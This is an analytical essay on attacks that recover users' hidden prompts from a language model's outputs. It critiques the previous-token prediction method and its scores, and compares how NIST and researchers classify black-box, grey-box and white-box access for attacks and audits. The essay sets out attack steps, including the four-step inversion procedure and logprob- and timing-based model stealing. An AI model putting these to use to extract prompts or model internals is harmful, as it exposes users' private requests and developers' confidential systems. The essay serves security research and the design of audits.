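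These texts don't give the inverse model examples of a prompt followed by an answer, so Suhail and colleagues then fine-tuned it briefly. They took 500 prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models, and kept 100 for testing. The target answered the other 400, and they trained the inverse model on each prompt and answer joined together and reversed.

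The attack itself has four steps:

1. Encode the target's answer with the inverse model's tokenizer.
2. Reverse the order of the tokens.
3. Let the inverse model continue the sequence, which produces the prompt's last token first.
4. Reverse the new tokens and decode them.

Suhail and colleagues gave the inverse model the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, but started from random weights so that it would learn only from the target. A model that already knew English could have guessed a plausible prompt from general knowledge.

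Qwen3-0.6B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so one epoch takes 150,000 requests and about 38 million generated tokens (150,000 × 256). This took about an hour on one A100, a data-centre GPU. 38 million tokens is not a lot, although *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, warns that the resources needed to train a separate inversion model can make such attacks impractical in black-box settings. NightVision typically used about 10,000 times as many tokens to estimate a model's hidden dimension. Output2prompt's training answers total at most 123 million tokens, which PTP would pass in its fourth epoch.

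### Results on ShareGPT prompts

The table gives average scores for the recovered prompts, all on scales from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, but not necessarily side by side. The first row for output2prompt shows its best version, which was trained on 30,000 other prompts and then on the same 400 as PTP.

| Method | Target | Exact | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
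|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 64.8 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 |
| PTP | Qwen3-0.6B Base | 35.1 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
| PTP, Qwen inverse model | Llama-2 7B Chat | 17 | 12 | 17 | 33 | 84 |
| PTP, T5 inverse model | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 12.6 | 47.7 |
| output2prompt | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 25.4 | 21.0 | 40.6 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| output2prompt, Qwen inverse model | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 16.1 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 80.3 |
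| Reverse prompt engineering | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 65.3 |

PTP's exact score of 64.77 is far above output2prompt's 25.44. Suhail and colleagues write that PTP wins on all measures of token overlap, but output2prompt leads by about 3 points on both ROUGE-L and cosine similarity. The margin of error on PTP's ROUGE-L alone is 4.3 points, so the two methods may be equally good at recovering a prompt's general content.

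Successful recoveries can be very close to the original prompt. When someone asked for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for the brand Semilac, PTP reproduced the request word for word but added a second question about making the campaign effective. The inverse model can also generate several candidate prompts for one answer. For an answer about finding out competitors' prices, one of seven candidates matched the original prompt exactly, and the others were different questions about pricing or competitors.

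An attacker could send each guess back to the target and keep the one that best reproduces the original answer. Suhail and colleagues sent the guesses back only to measure how similar the new answers were to the originals. The answers to PTP's prompts scored 88.1 on cosine similarity, and the answers to prompts from reverse prompt engineering scored 88.8, although the latter prompts shared almost no wording with the originals. The paper defines prompt inversion as finding any prompt that leads to a similar response, so the two methods could count as about equally successful. PTP did better on stricter measures such as BERT F1, which matches words by their meaning in context. Its answers scored 85.5 on that measure, compared with 73.7 for reverse prompt engineering.

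The results also depend on which prompts the attacker uses for fine-tuning. Suhail and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches formatting, because it barely changes the inverse model's error on held-out prompts. They show that training on the 400 prompts alone, without the 256-token texts, works poorly. But when they fine-tuned on 30,000 prompts from another collection, Instructions-2M, and tested on ShareGPT, PTP's BLEU was 25.8. Output2prompt scored 34.3 after training on Instructions-2M without ShareGPT. If both tests used the chat version of Qwen, PTP loses its BLEU advantage when the attacker has no prompts from the target collection, which matters if they don't know what kind of prompt they are looking for.

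### What the exact score measures

The exact scores can't be what the paper describes. Its appendix defines an exact match as a recovered prompt that is identical to the original at the token level. Such a prompt has a token F1 of 100, and no prompt can score below zero, so if 65 out of 100 prompts were identical, the average token F1 would be at least 65. Yet the exact score is higher than token F1 in every row of the table. Morris and colleagues report token F1 well above the exact score, as expected.

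BLEU leads to the same conclusion, because it also gives identical prompts of this length a score of 100. Output2prompt with a Qwen inverse model has an exact score of 16.1 but a BLEU of 5.5, so at most 5.5% of its prompts can have been identical to the originals. The score of 64.77 is also odd, since a percentage of 100 prompts must be a whole number unless the researchers averaged several runs. Suhail and colleagues also describe a histogram of exact scores with many near 1 and a tail of lower ones, whereas a yes-or-no measure would produce only zeros and ones.

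The token F1 scores don't fit the metric's definition either. Ordinary token F1 counts all the words two texts share, including the in-order ones that ROUGE-L counts, so it should be at least as high as ROUGE-L if both use the same units. But for output2prompt, token F1 is 21.0 and ROUGE-L is 69.9.

Both scores may compare the texts position by position. Take the earlier example in which the prompt is "What is the capital of Colombia" and the guess adds "city" after "capital". The first four words match, but the extra word shifts everything after it:

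| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the prompt's positions that match | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Token F1 if words must be in the same position | 2 × 4 / (6 + 7) | 62% |
| Ordinary token F1 | 2 × 6 / (6 + 7) | 92% |
| ROUGE-L | 2 × 6 / (6 + 7) | 92% |

Position-by-position scoring puts "exact" slightly above token F1 and both well below ROUGE-L, as in output2prompt's results. This is only a guess at how Suhail and colleagues calculated the scores. If it is right, the comparison puts output2prompt at a disadvantage, because one extra word near the beginning of a guessed prompt can ruin its score.

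The published averages still set upper limits on the share of prompts recovered exactly, because an average can't be lower than that share. For PTP, the share is at most 63% on Qwen Chat and 12% on Llama-2. For the best version of output2prompt, it is at most 21%. The Qwen Chat figure may be close to its limit, since Suhail and colleagues describe a large group of near-perfect recoveries. PTP probably recovers more prompts exactly than output2prompt, but these scores don't show how many more.

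### Does the attack need the tokenizer?

Suhail and colleagues defend their use of the target's tokenizer by distinguishing between two goals. An attacker who wants to recover the exact token IDs needs that tokenizer, but one who wants only the meaning can give the inverse model its own. They therefore regard tokenizer access as an explicit assumption of exact recovery rather than a hidden dependency of the method.

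This is correct as a claim about what is possible, but understated. The output2prompt paper showed on Llama-2 that an attacker can also recover the exact text without the target's tokenizer.

But PTP as Suhail and colleagues describe it uses the target's vocabulary from the first step. The attacker seeds the target with every token in its vocabulary, whether the attacker wants to recover the token IDs or only the meaning. Someone who had never seen the tokenizer wouldn't know which 150,000 strings to send.

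This dependence may be easy to remove. The seed is only one of the 256 tokens in each text, and the target generates the other 255. The seed probably serves mainly to vary the texts, and a long list of ordinary words might do that nearly as well. For Claude, an attacker could use the 36,495 tokens that ctoc recovered. Suhail and colleagues prefer single tokens from the vocabulary because longer seeds would require assumptions about what prompts look like. They don't test a list of seeds from another source.

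The type of access is a bigger obstacle. PTP needs the target to continue from a bare token, as a model does when given raw text. A chat service puts the user's message into a conversation format, and the model answers it. Someone who sends "hing" will probably get a question about what they meant. The attacker could train on such replies, but they would be a different kind of data from the texts in these experiments. Suhail and colleagues ran open models, so they could request raw continuations even though they limited themselves to text.

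They also controlled the sampling. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow this, so an attacker would have to use OpenAI's settings. PTP might still work, since it mainly needs varied text, but this is another way the experiments differ from an attack on a current closed model. A "strict black-box setting" that includes raw continuations and adjustable sampling gives an attacker more access than many customers have.

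### What the tests on Llama and GPT-4o show

Suhail and colleagues used a Qwen inverse model on answers from Llama-2 7B Chat to see what happens when the two models differ. The exact score fell from 64.77 to 17, while cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84. They attribute the drop in the stricter scores to mismatched vocabularies and tokenization, and say the high cosine similarity suggests that the inverse model can often recover the meaning anyway.

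The test can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because Llama-2 7B also differs in architecture, training data and answering style, and has about 12 times as many parameters. Suhail and colleagues also don't say which vocabulary supplied the seeds for this test. If the inverse model was trained only on Qwen's texts, Llama's writing would have been new to it as well as the tokenizer.

The high cosine similarity is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because Output2prompt with a Qwen inverse model reached a cosine similarity of 80 with a BLEU score of 5.5. The drop for Llama was much larger on BERT F1, from 81 to 60.

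A second test targeted GPT-4o with an inverse model trained only on Qwen3-0.6B Chat. The researchers encoded GPT-4o's answers with Qwen's tokenizer, had the inverse model guess the prompts and sent the guesses back to GPT-4o. This attack uses neither the target's tokenizer nor any training text from the target. Exact recovery fell substantially, but BERT F1 was 82 for the prompts and 85 for the new answers.

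The score of 82 is slightly higher than PTP's 81 on Qwen itself, and far higher than its 60 on Llama. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama-2 shares Qwen's tokenizer, so a mismatched tokenizer can't be the whole reason for Llama's low score.

An example from the GPT-4o test shows how loosely these scores measure meaning. The original prompt was about how to contact competitors to find out their pricing strategies. GPT-4o's answer included a warning that asking them directly could break competition law, and suggestions for legal alternatives. The recovered prompt was about "current and future trends" in pricing strategies and how to increase market share, and GPT-4o's answer to it covered methods such as changing prices with demand. Suhail and colleagues count this as preserving the context and intent. But the recovered prompt is a different question on the same topic, so it would mislead an attacker who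 wanted to know what the user had asked.

Another pair of experiments changed the inverse models. Switching output2prompt from T5 to Qwen gave it the target's tokenizer, but its exact score fell from 25.4 to 16.1, which suggests that sharing a tokenizer isn't enough to make an attack work. Switching PTP from Qwen to T5 reduced its exact score to 2.8. Both experiments also changed the architecture, so the second result doesn't show that PTP needs a shared tokenizer. Suhail and colleagues point out that T5 had already learned to write forwards, which would hinder a method that has to write backwards.

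### An experiment that would isolate the tokenizer

Because PTP trains its inverse model from scratch, a researcher could change the tokenizer while keeping almost everything else the same. The target would be Qwen3-0.6B Chat throughout. The alternative tokenizer would be a new one, trained on public text to have as many tokens as Qwen's, so that the inverse models would all have the same number of parameters. Four runs would cover the possibilities:

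| Run | Seeds | Inverse model's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Qwen's vocabulary | Qwen's |
| B | Qwen's vocabulary | New |
| C | Public word list of the same length | Qwen's |
| D | Public word list of the same length | New |

Runs A and B would train on the same texts, and so would C and D. The researcher would decode every guess and compare it with the original prompt character by character, which treats both tokenizers equally. They would then encode the recovered text with Qwen's tokenizer and count how many prompts had every token ID right.

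If A recovered more prompts character for character than B, sharing the target's tokenizer would help the inverse model find the text, and Suhail and colleagues would have understated its importance in their defence. If the two did equally well, the attacker would need the tokenizer only for the final conversion into IDs. Comparing A with C would show whether the seeds have to come from the target's vocabulary. Only run D could support a claim that the attack works without the tokenizer, because it represents an attacker who doesn't know it.

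This would need more than 100 test prompts. With a success rate near 65%, the standard error on 100 prompts is almost 5 percentage points, so a real difference of 5 points could easily be missed. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 1 point. The researcher should also repeat each run with different random starting weights. Most laboratories could run the experiment, since generating the text would take about an hour per epoch on one GPU.

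### Other meanings of semi-black-box

Suhail and colleagues use "semi-black-box" in a heading without defining it. From the text below it, the label seems to describe an attacker who sees only text but has the target's tokenizer. Researchers had already used the term for other kinds of access, including in a 2019 paper by Wu, Liu and colleagues, *Semi-black-box Attacks Against Speech Recognition Systems Using Adversarial Samples*.

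The label also appears in work on bit-flip attacks, which damage a neural network by changing individual bits of its weights in memory. An attacker can flip bits with rowhammer, which accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. *DeepHammer* (2020) presented a rowhammer attack that required full knowledge of the network, and it proposed a "semi-black box" version as future work. In that version, the attacker would not know the exact weights but might know the architecture, because many applications adapt a well-known one. The attacker could then train a substitute network on the target's answers and use it to work out which bits to flip.

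*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) uses "semi-black-box" in another sense. The attacker starts without the architecture, weights or training data, but runs a program on the same machine as the target. The program infers the architecture from traces in the processor's cache, then uses rowhammer to read part of the weights. When the attacker had recovered 80% of an image classifier's weights, flipping 20 bits out of 28 million reduced its accuracy from 69.84% to 9%. With 60% recovered, accuracy fell only to 50%.

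The label "semi-black-box" has been used for attackers with very different levels of access. Ghavami and colleagues' attacker starts with no knowledge of the network but obtains most of its weights during the attack, while Suhail and colleagues' attacker starts with a tokenizer, which the company may have published itself, and never learns any weights.

The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives "semi-white" as another name for grey-box access, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. Unlike Suhail and colleagues, it counts logits among the ordinary outputs that a black-box attacker sees.

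Another survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), objects that some research described as black-box uses grey-box access. PTP could face the same objection even without the tokenizer. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), which studies attacks on fine-tuned models, defines a black-box attacker as one who can send prompts and see sampled answers but has no auxiliary data. It classes an attacker as grey-box if they also have a sample of the same kind of data as the target's, or if they know the underlying model and its instruction template. PTP's 400 fine-tuning prompts give it a similar advantage, because they come from the same collection as the 100 prompts it tries to recover.

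## How standards and papers classify the same access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to standardize the vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, including the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, but researchers still use these labels differently. Under NIST's definitions, an attacker who reads a model's logits can count as black-box, while a scheme written for auditors would classify the same access as grey-box.

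### Three sets of definitions

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send queries through the same interface as ordinary users. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

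NIST defines its three labels in a chapter on predictive AI, which covers systems such as image classifiers and spam filters. The chapter on generative AI, which covers language models, has sections on attackers' goals and capabilities but none on their knowledge. Applying the labels to a language model therefore means extending them slightly beyond their original scope.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, wrote their definitions for outside auditors. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, for example neuron activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. They also introduced two new terms:

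- With *de facto white-box* access, an auditor can run any process on the model through the company's systems but can't copy the weights.
- *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify access for investigators working after something has gone wrong. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model has white-box access, which includes the weights and the training data. The firm has grey-box access, which includes the logs, the system prompt and the record of the assistant's actions, but not the weights. An outside regulator has black-box access to the inputs, the outputs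 and anything else visible from outside, such as response times. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the labels a "coarse procedural shorthand" and expect real investigators to hold odd mixtures of evidence.

The table applies each scheme to the same items:

| What the outsider has | NIST | Casper and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
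| Text answers with logprobs | Black-box | Grey-box | Black-box, if logprobs count as outputs |
| Response times | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Black-box |
| System prompt and logs, but no weights | Not mentioned | Probably outside-the-box | Grey-box |
| Weights, but no training data | Grey-box | White-box | Part of white-box |
| Weights and training data | White-box | White-box and outside-the-box | White-box |

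The fifth row is odd because developers of open-weight models often keep their training data private. By NIST's general definition, an attacker who runs SODA on such a model is therefore only a grey-box attacker. NIST applies a different standard in its section on evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a model misclassifies it. There, Vassilev and colleagues require a white-box attacker to know only the architecture and the parameters.

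The fourth row matters for prompt inversion because a grey-box investigator in the forensic sense already has the system prompt, which many attackers in this field are trying to recover. A reader who sees output2prompt described as "black-box" and PETAL as "grey-box" might assume that PETAL's attacker has seen the logs.

The forensic scheme also lists membership inference as a technique for white-box investigators. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an attack that needs only query access, which fits PETAL better.

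Researchers who use the same scheme can still classify the same access differently. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, adopted Casper and colleagues' access levels but rated tests that use gradients as "grey to light-grey-box". In Casper and colleagues' table, gradients become available only with de facto white-box access.

### Scores and decisions

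NIST counts probabilities as ordinary outputs because its definitions come from research on classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box evasion attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label.

Suppose an image classifier gives a picture a 0.600 probability of being a cat. The attacker brightens one pixel by 0.01, and the probability falls to 0.598. The slope for that pixel is

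(0.598 − 0.600) / 0.01 = −0.2

so brightening it further should make the model less sure. Repeating this for other pixels gives an estimate of the gradient without any access to the weights. A decision-based attacker sees "cat" both times and learns almost nothing from the change. One solution, the Boundary Attack, explores the border between two labels by taking random steps and rejecting the bad ones.

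For a language model, the chosen token corresponds to the label and the logprobs to the scores, which is why He and colleagues could call PETAL "label-only". By this analogy, the attack by Carlini and colleagues is score-based and output2prompt is decision-based, and NIST would call both black-box.

The analogy with classifiers is imperfect. A doctor who asks a classifier whether a scan shows a tumour also wants to know how confident it is, so the probability is part of the product. Most customers who ask a language model for a letter want only the text and never look at the 100,000 or so probabilities behind each token. It is therefore more natural to treat those probabilities as internal, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly give logits as an example of a model's internal state.

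The distinction between scores and decisions is also less clear for language models, because they usually sample tokens according to their probabilities. If "tea" has a probability of 0.665, it will come up about 665 times in 1,000 samples, so an attacker who sees only text can estimate its score. This works badly for rare tokens. Morris and colleagues compared repeated sampling with their bisection method and found that bisection recovered useful probabilities in fewer queries.

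### What papers call their own access

*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray Box LLM Behavior Analysis*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a way to detect hallucinations and data contamination (test material that has leaked into the training data) from the token probabilities at every step of an answer. The paper classifies the method as grey-box because it uses more than text but no activations. Nazir and colleagues designed PILS to use nearly the same information, in compressed form, but they describe its target as a black box.

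In the next table, the last two columns apply the definitions of NIST and of Casper and colleagues to each method:

| Method | Access used | Label in use | NIST | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' attack | Logprobs and logit bias | Black-box | Black-box | Grey-box |
| NightVision | Logprob of the chosen token, temperature, response times | Restricted black-box | Black-box | Grey-box |
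| Logit-to-text | All next-token probabilities | None, access described in words | Black-box | Grey-box |
| PILS | Logprobs of fixed tokens at many steps | Black-box | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Output signatures | Token probabilities at every step | Grey-box | Black-box | Grey-box |
| output2prompt | Text | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Previous-token prediction | Text, raw continuations, tokenizer | Strict black-box | Black-box or grey-box | Black-box, unless the tokenizer counts |
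| PETAL | Single generated tokens, tokenizer | Label-only (grey-box according to Yi and Li) | Black-box or grey-box | Black-box, unless the tokenizer counts |
| SODA | Weights, with logits or text | White-box by common usage | Grey-box or white-box | White-box |

Only output2prompt has the same label in all three columns. Of the five methods that use probabilities, three are labelled black-box in some form, one is labelled grey-box and one has no label. Morris and colleagues avoided the problem by listing the kinds of access they considered, from the full distribution down to text alone.

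### Why the labels disagree

One reason is that researchers had for years used "black-box" to describe attacks that used classifiers' confidence scores before anybody tried to steal part of a language model. Carlini and colleagues followed that usage.

The access that APIs give ordinary customers has also changed. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues wrote that their attack needed only "typical API access", because OpenAI and Google offered the necessary settings to ordinary customers. They listed three kinds of API: one that returned every logit, which they called a strawman; one that returned the top logprobs and accepted a logit bias, which they described as current; and one that accepted a logit bias but returned no logprobs, which they thought companies might move to. By July 2026, Ellis and colleagues were treating a single logprob, with no logit bias, as the minimum that a modern API returns,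 and GPT-6 Astra doesn't return even that. If "black-box" means whatever an ordinary customer can see, the same attack that was black-box in 2024 no longer is.

A third likely reason is that an attack looks more impressive if it works with less access. We can't tell researchers' motives from their papers, but the comparisons tend to favour the method each paper introduces. Zhang and colleagues write that the methods they compare with output2prompt all assume much stronger adversaries. Li and Klabjan reply that output2prompt still needs the user's questions to reconstruct a system prompt, while their own method relies only on the model's outputs. But their method also asks a language model, which can be the target itself, to guess the prompt from those outputs, and Zhang and colleagues' threat model doesn't allow such requests. Suhail and colleagues list "text outputs" as the access required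 by both output2prompt and previous-token prediction. Their comparison omits the tokenizer, raw continuations and control over sampling. It also lists their own method's training data as none or synthetic, leaving out the 400 real prompts used for fine-tuning.

Ellis and colleagues call the threat model for their attack, NightVision, "strictly weaker" than Carlini and colleagues' because the attacker gets less information from each answer. That is true of the logprobs, but NightVision also uses response times to estimate a model's depth, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly exclude timing from what their attacker can observe. Each attack therefore needs information that the other doesn't.

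There is some experimental evidence that comparing attacks with different levels of access can mislead. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less access. When they let one of the older attacks use substitute models too, the newer paper's claim to be better no longer held.

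### Is a tokenizer a feature representation?

Vassilev and colleagues don't mention tokenizers in their definition of grey-box attacks, but they say that grey-box attackers commonly know the "feature representation". They explain that this matters when developers extract features from the data before training a model, as is common in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

A malware detector might reduce each program to a few numbers, such as its size, the number of files it opens and whether it contacts a server. An attacker who knows this can change only those properties. A tokenizer is quite similar, because developers fix it before they train the model and it converts raw text into the numbers that the model receives instead. By this reading, previous-token prediction and PETAL are grey-box attacks.

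Feature extraction usually discards most of the input, and knowing what is discarded helps an attacker. A tokenizer loses only minor details, such as the style of some quotation marks. A feature such as file size also measures something about the program, whereas a token ID is just a name. In the toy tokenizer, "this" becomes 5 and 7, but the developer could have assigned any other two numbers before training. The features that a language model computes with are the vectors in its input table, which are weights.

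The definition's wording doesn't settle the classification either, because Vassilev and colleagues mention the feature representation together with access to data from the same distribution as the training data, and don't say whether one of the two is enough. A tokenizer is literally a feature representation, but it gives an attacker much less than the malware example does, so it is a weak basis for putting previous-token prediction in the same category as an attack that uses all the weights but no training data.

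### Does a public tokenizer count as access?

One can argue that having a public file isn't access, because anyone can download it without contacting the target. If public knowledge counted as access, knowing a model's price or maximum input length might count too, and hardly any attack would be black-box. Vassilev and colleagues also describe black-box attackers as using interfaces that are available for normal use, and normal use of logit bias requires token IDs.

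A good counterargument is that LLaMA's weights are also public, yet nobody calls an attack that uses them black-box. The usual labels describe what an attacker can do with something, regardless of how they got it. A tokenizer lets them convert text into exact token IDs, split a passage as PETAL requires, and interpret token lengths in encrypted traffic. A company can also withhold its tokenizer, as Anthropic does for its current models, which would make little sense if it were useless to outsiders.

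Defenders of the black-box label could fairly answer that the weights determine everything the model computes, while a tokenizer determines very little of it. That difference in degree is a reason to call tokenizer knowledge a small amount of access, but not a reason to leave it out of the description.

In practice, the answer also depends on the target model. An attacker running PETAL against GPT-5 can download o200k_base and split the text exactly, but against Claude Opus 4.8 they would have to rely on a reconstruction such as *ctok*, whose token boundaries may be wrong. The gap is wider for previous-token prediction, because no public reconstruction provides Claude's token IDs. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that an attack had reconstructed a prompt to Claude token for token.

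The procedure is the same against both models. A reader who sees only the label "black-box" on a result for an open model could easily assume the attack would work just as well on Claude.

### Transfer attacks

Transfer attacks cause a similar problem. The label describes the attacker's access to the target, but much of the attack's power comes from another model. The attacker takes a substitute model whose weights they have, uses its gradients to find an input that makes the substitute fail, and sends that input to the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers got past ProofPoint's email protection by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

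NIST allows transfer attacks under black-box access, as do Casper and colleagues. This makes sense for the target model, since the attacker has seen nothing inside it. But the attacker has full white-box access to the substitute, and how much that helps depends on how similar the two models are. Morris and colleagues' inverter for Llama-2 7B had a token F1 of 78 on that model, 55 on the 13B version and 53 on the 70B version.

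An attacker's substitute model may have little in common with the target, or it may be the same model, as when the attacker runs a private copy of the open-weight model behind a web service. Targets fine-tuned from an open model fall in between. Suppose a company makes small changes to Llama and sells the result under its own name. An attacker who uses the original Llama's gradients to search for prompts is making a transfer attack. The same steps would be a white-box attack if the company had changed nothing, and the attacker may not know whether it did.

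Suya and colleagues record the substitute model separately from access to the target. They put pure transfer attacks in a category with no interactive access, and rate any ready-made substitute by how far its training data overlaps with the target's. They reason that a substitute trained on similar private data gives an attacker some of the benefit of that data, even if the attacker never sees it.

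Several attacks on language models include a transfer step that their labels leave out. PETAL uses GPT-2 XL to learn how similarity relates to probability, and NightVision uses open models to learn how response time relates to depth. Suhail and colleagues tested GPT-4o with an inverse model trained on Qwen's text. That test didn't need GPT-4o's tokenizer, so it fits the label "strict black-box" better than their main experiments do.

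### Describing access along several axes

Suya and colleagues replaced the single label with four separate properties:

1. **Interactive queries.** Either the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, or they can't.
2. **Feedback detail.** The API may return only a label, the scores of the top few labels, or the scores of all of them.
3. **Quality of auxiliary data.** The attacker's own data may have no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data that the target was trained on.
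4. **Quantity of auxiliary data.** The attacker either has enough data to train a useful model or doesn't.

Feedback only matters if the attacker can send queries, so there are four combinations of queries and feedback. There are six combinations of data quality and quantity, which gives 24 settings in total. The 164 attacks in the survey covered only 12 of them. Just one attack was designed for an API that returns the top few scores, although Suya and colleagues think most real services work this way.

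They then adapted a strong attack to that neglected setting. The adapted attack easily beat the existing one but still did worse than an attack that used only labels. Extra information should never hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it, so the result reflects how little the setting had been studied. An attack that performs poorly with generous access therefore doesn't prove that the access is harmless.

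Classifying access to language models requires at least three more axes: *tokenizer knowledge*, *sampling control* and *query budget*. The survey omits the first two because image classifiers have no tokenizer and don't sample their answers. It mentions query limits only as a detail of interactive access, but query budgets for language models vary so much that they need their own axis. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while NightVision may send a single prompt a million times.

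The table applies these axes to three attacks that all carry some version of the black-box label. It combines the quality and quantity of auxiliary data in one row:

| Axis | NightVision | output2prompt | Previous-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive queries | Throughout | For training, and to question an assistant about its system prompt | For training only |
| Feedback detail | One logprob per token, and response times | Text | Text |
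| Auxiliary data | Open models of known size | 30,000 prompts and a pretrained T5 | 400 prompts from the collection under attack |
| Tokenizer knowledge | A rough vocabulary size | None | The whole vocabulary |
| Sampling control | Temperature of 2 | Temperature of 1.5 for user prompts | Raw continuations with chosen temperature, top-k and top-p |
| Query budget | About 400 billion tokens | 1.92 million training answers, then 64 answers or 4 questions | About 38 million tokens per epoch, then one answer |

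NightVision needs the vocabulary size only to estimate the total number of parameters, and a poor guess adds limited error. The formula includes a term equal to twice the vocabulary size times the hidden dimension. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, guessing 200,000 tokens when the true number is 32,000 adds about 1.4 billion parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is a 17% error, well below the attack's average error of about 53%.

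Most papers' tables leave out sampling control, though it can affect how well an attack works. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1, output2prompt's BLEU on Llama-2 Chat fell from 57 to 45, because the 64 answers became more alike. An attacker who collects answers that other people have published can't choose the temperature, and neither can anyone who attacks GPT-6 Astra.

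The table also shows that none of the three attacks is clearly the most black-box. One attack clearly requires less access than another only if it requires less on at least one axis and no more on any other, and no pair in the table meets this condition. Output2prompt doesn't need the tokenizer, but it uses 75 times as many real prompts as previous-token prediction. NightVision needs no prompts written by real users, but it needs a logprob for every token and a very large budget.

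A description with this many parts is too long to use as a label. If each of the three new axes had only three levels, the 24 settings would become 648, most of them empty. But a paper can give the whole description in one row of a table, and readers could then check whether their own model allows the access the attack requires.

### What the labels mean for auditors

Auditors, unlike attackers, have to negotiate for access, so the wording of an agreement can determine what they can test. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access because it reveals no proprietary code, still works if the company changes its training methods, and ensures that whatever the auditor finds comes from the system itself. They accept that some audits need more access, and suggest working out how much by treating the audit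 as a statistical test and asking what evidence the test requires.

Casper and colleagues put more weight on the limits of black-box audits, which are unreliable at finding rare failures and don't let an auditor test a model separately from the filters around it. Tlaie and Farrell compare such audits to doing biology without a microscope. Companies have an interest in this dispute. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

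Suppose a regulator adopts Cen and Alur's minimum and guarantees auditors "black-box access". An auditor who follows NIST could ask for logits. The company could return only text, replying that Cen and Alur give log probabilities as an example of grey-box access. The auditor would lose the most reliable way to check whether the company had quietly replaced the model. Without the tokenizer, they also couldn't count tokens independently to check a customer's bill. An agreement that lists the logprobs, sampling settings, system prompts and tokenizer files an auditor will receive would avoid that argument.
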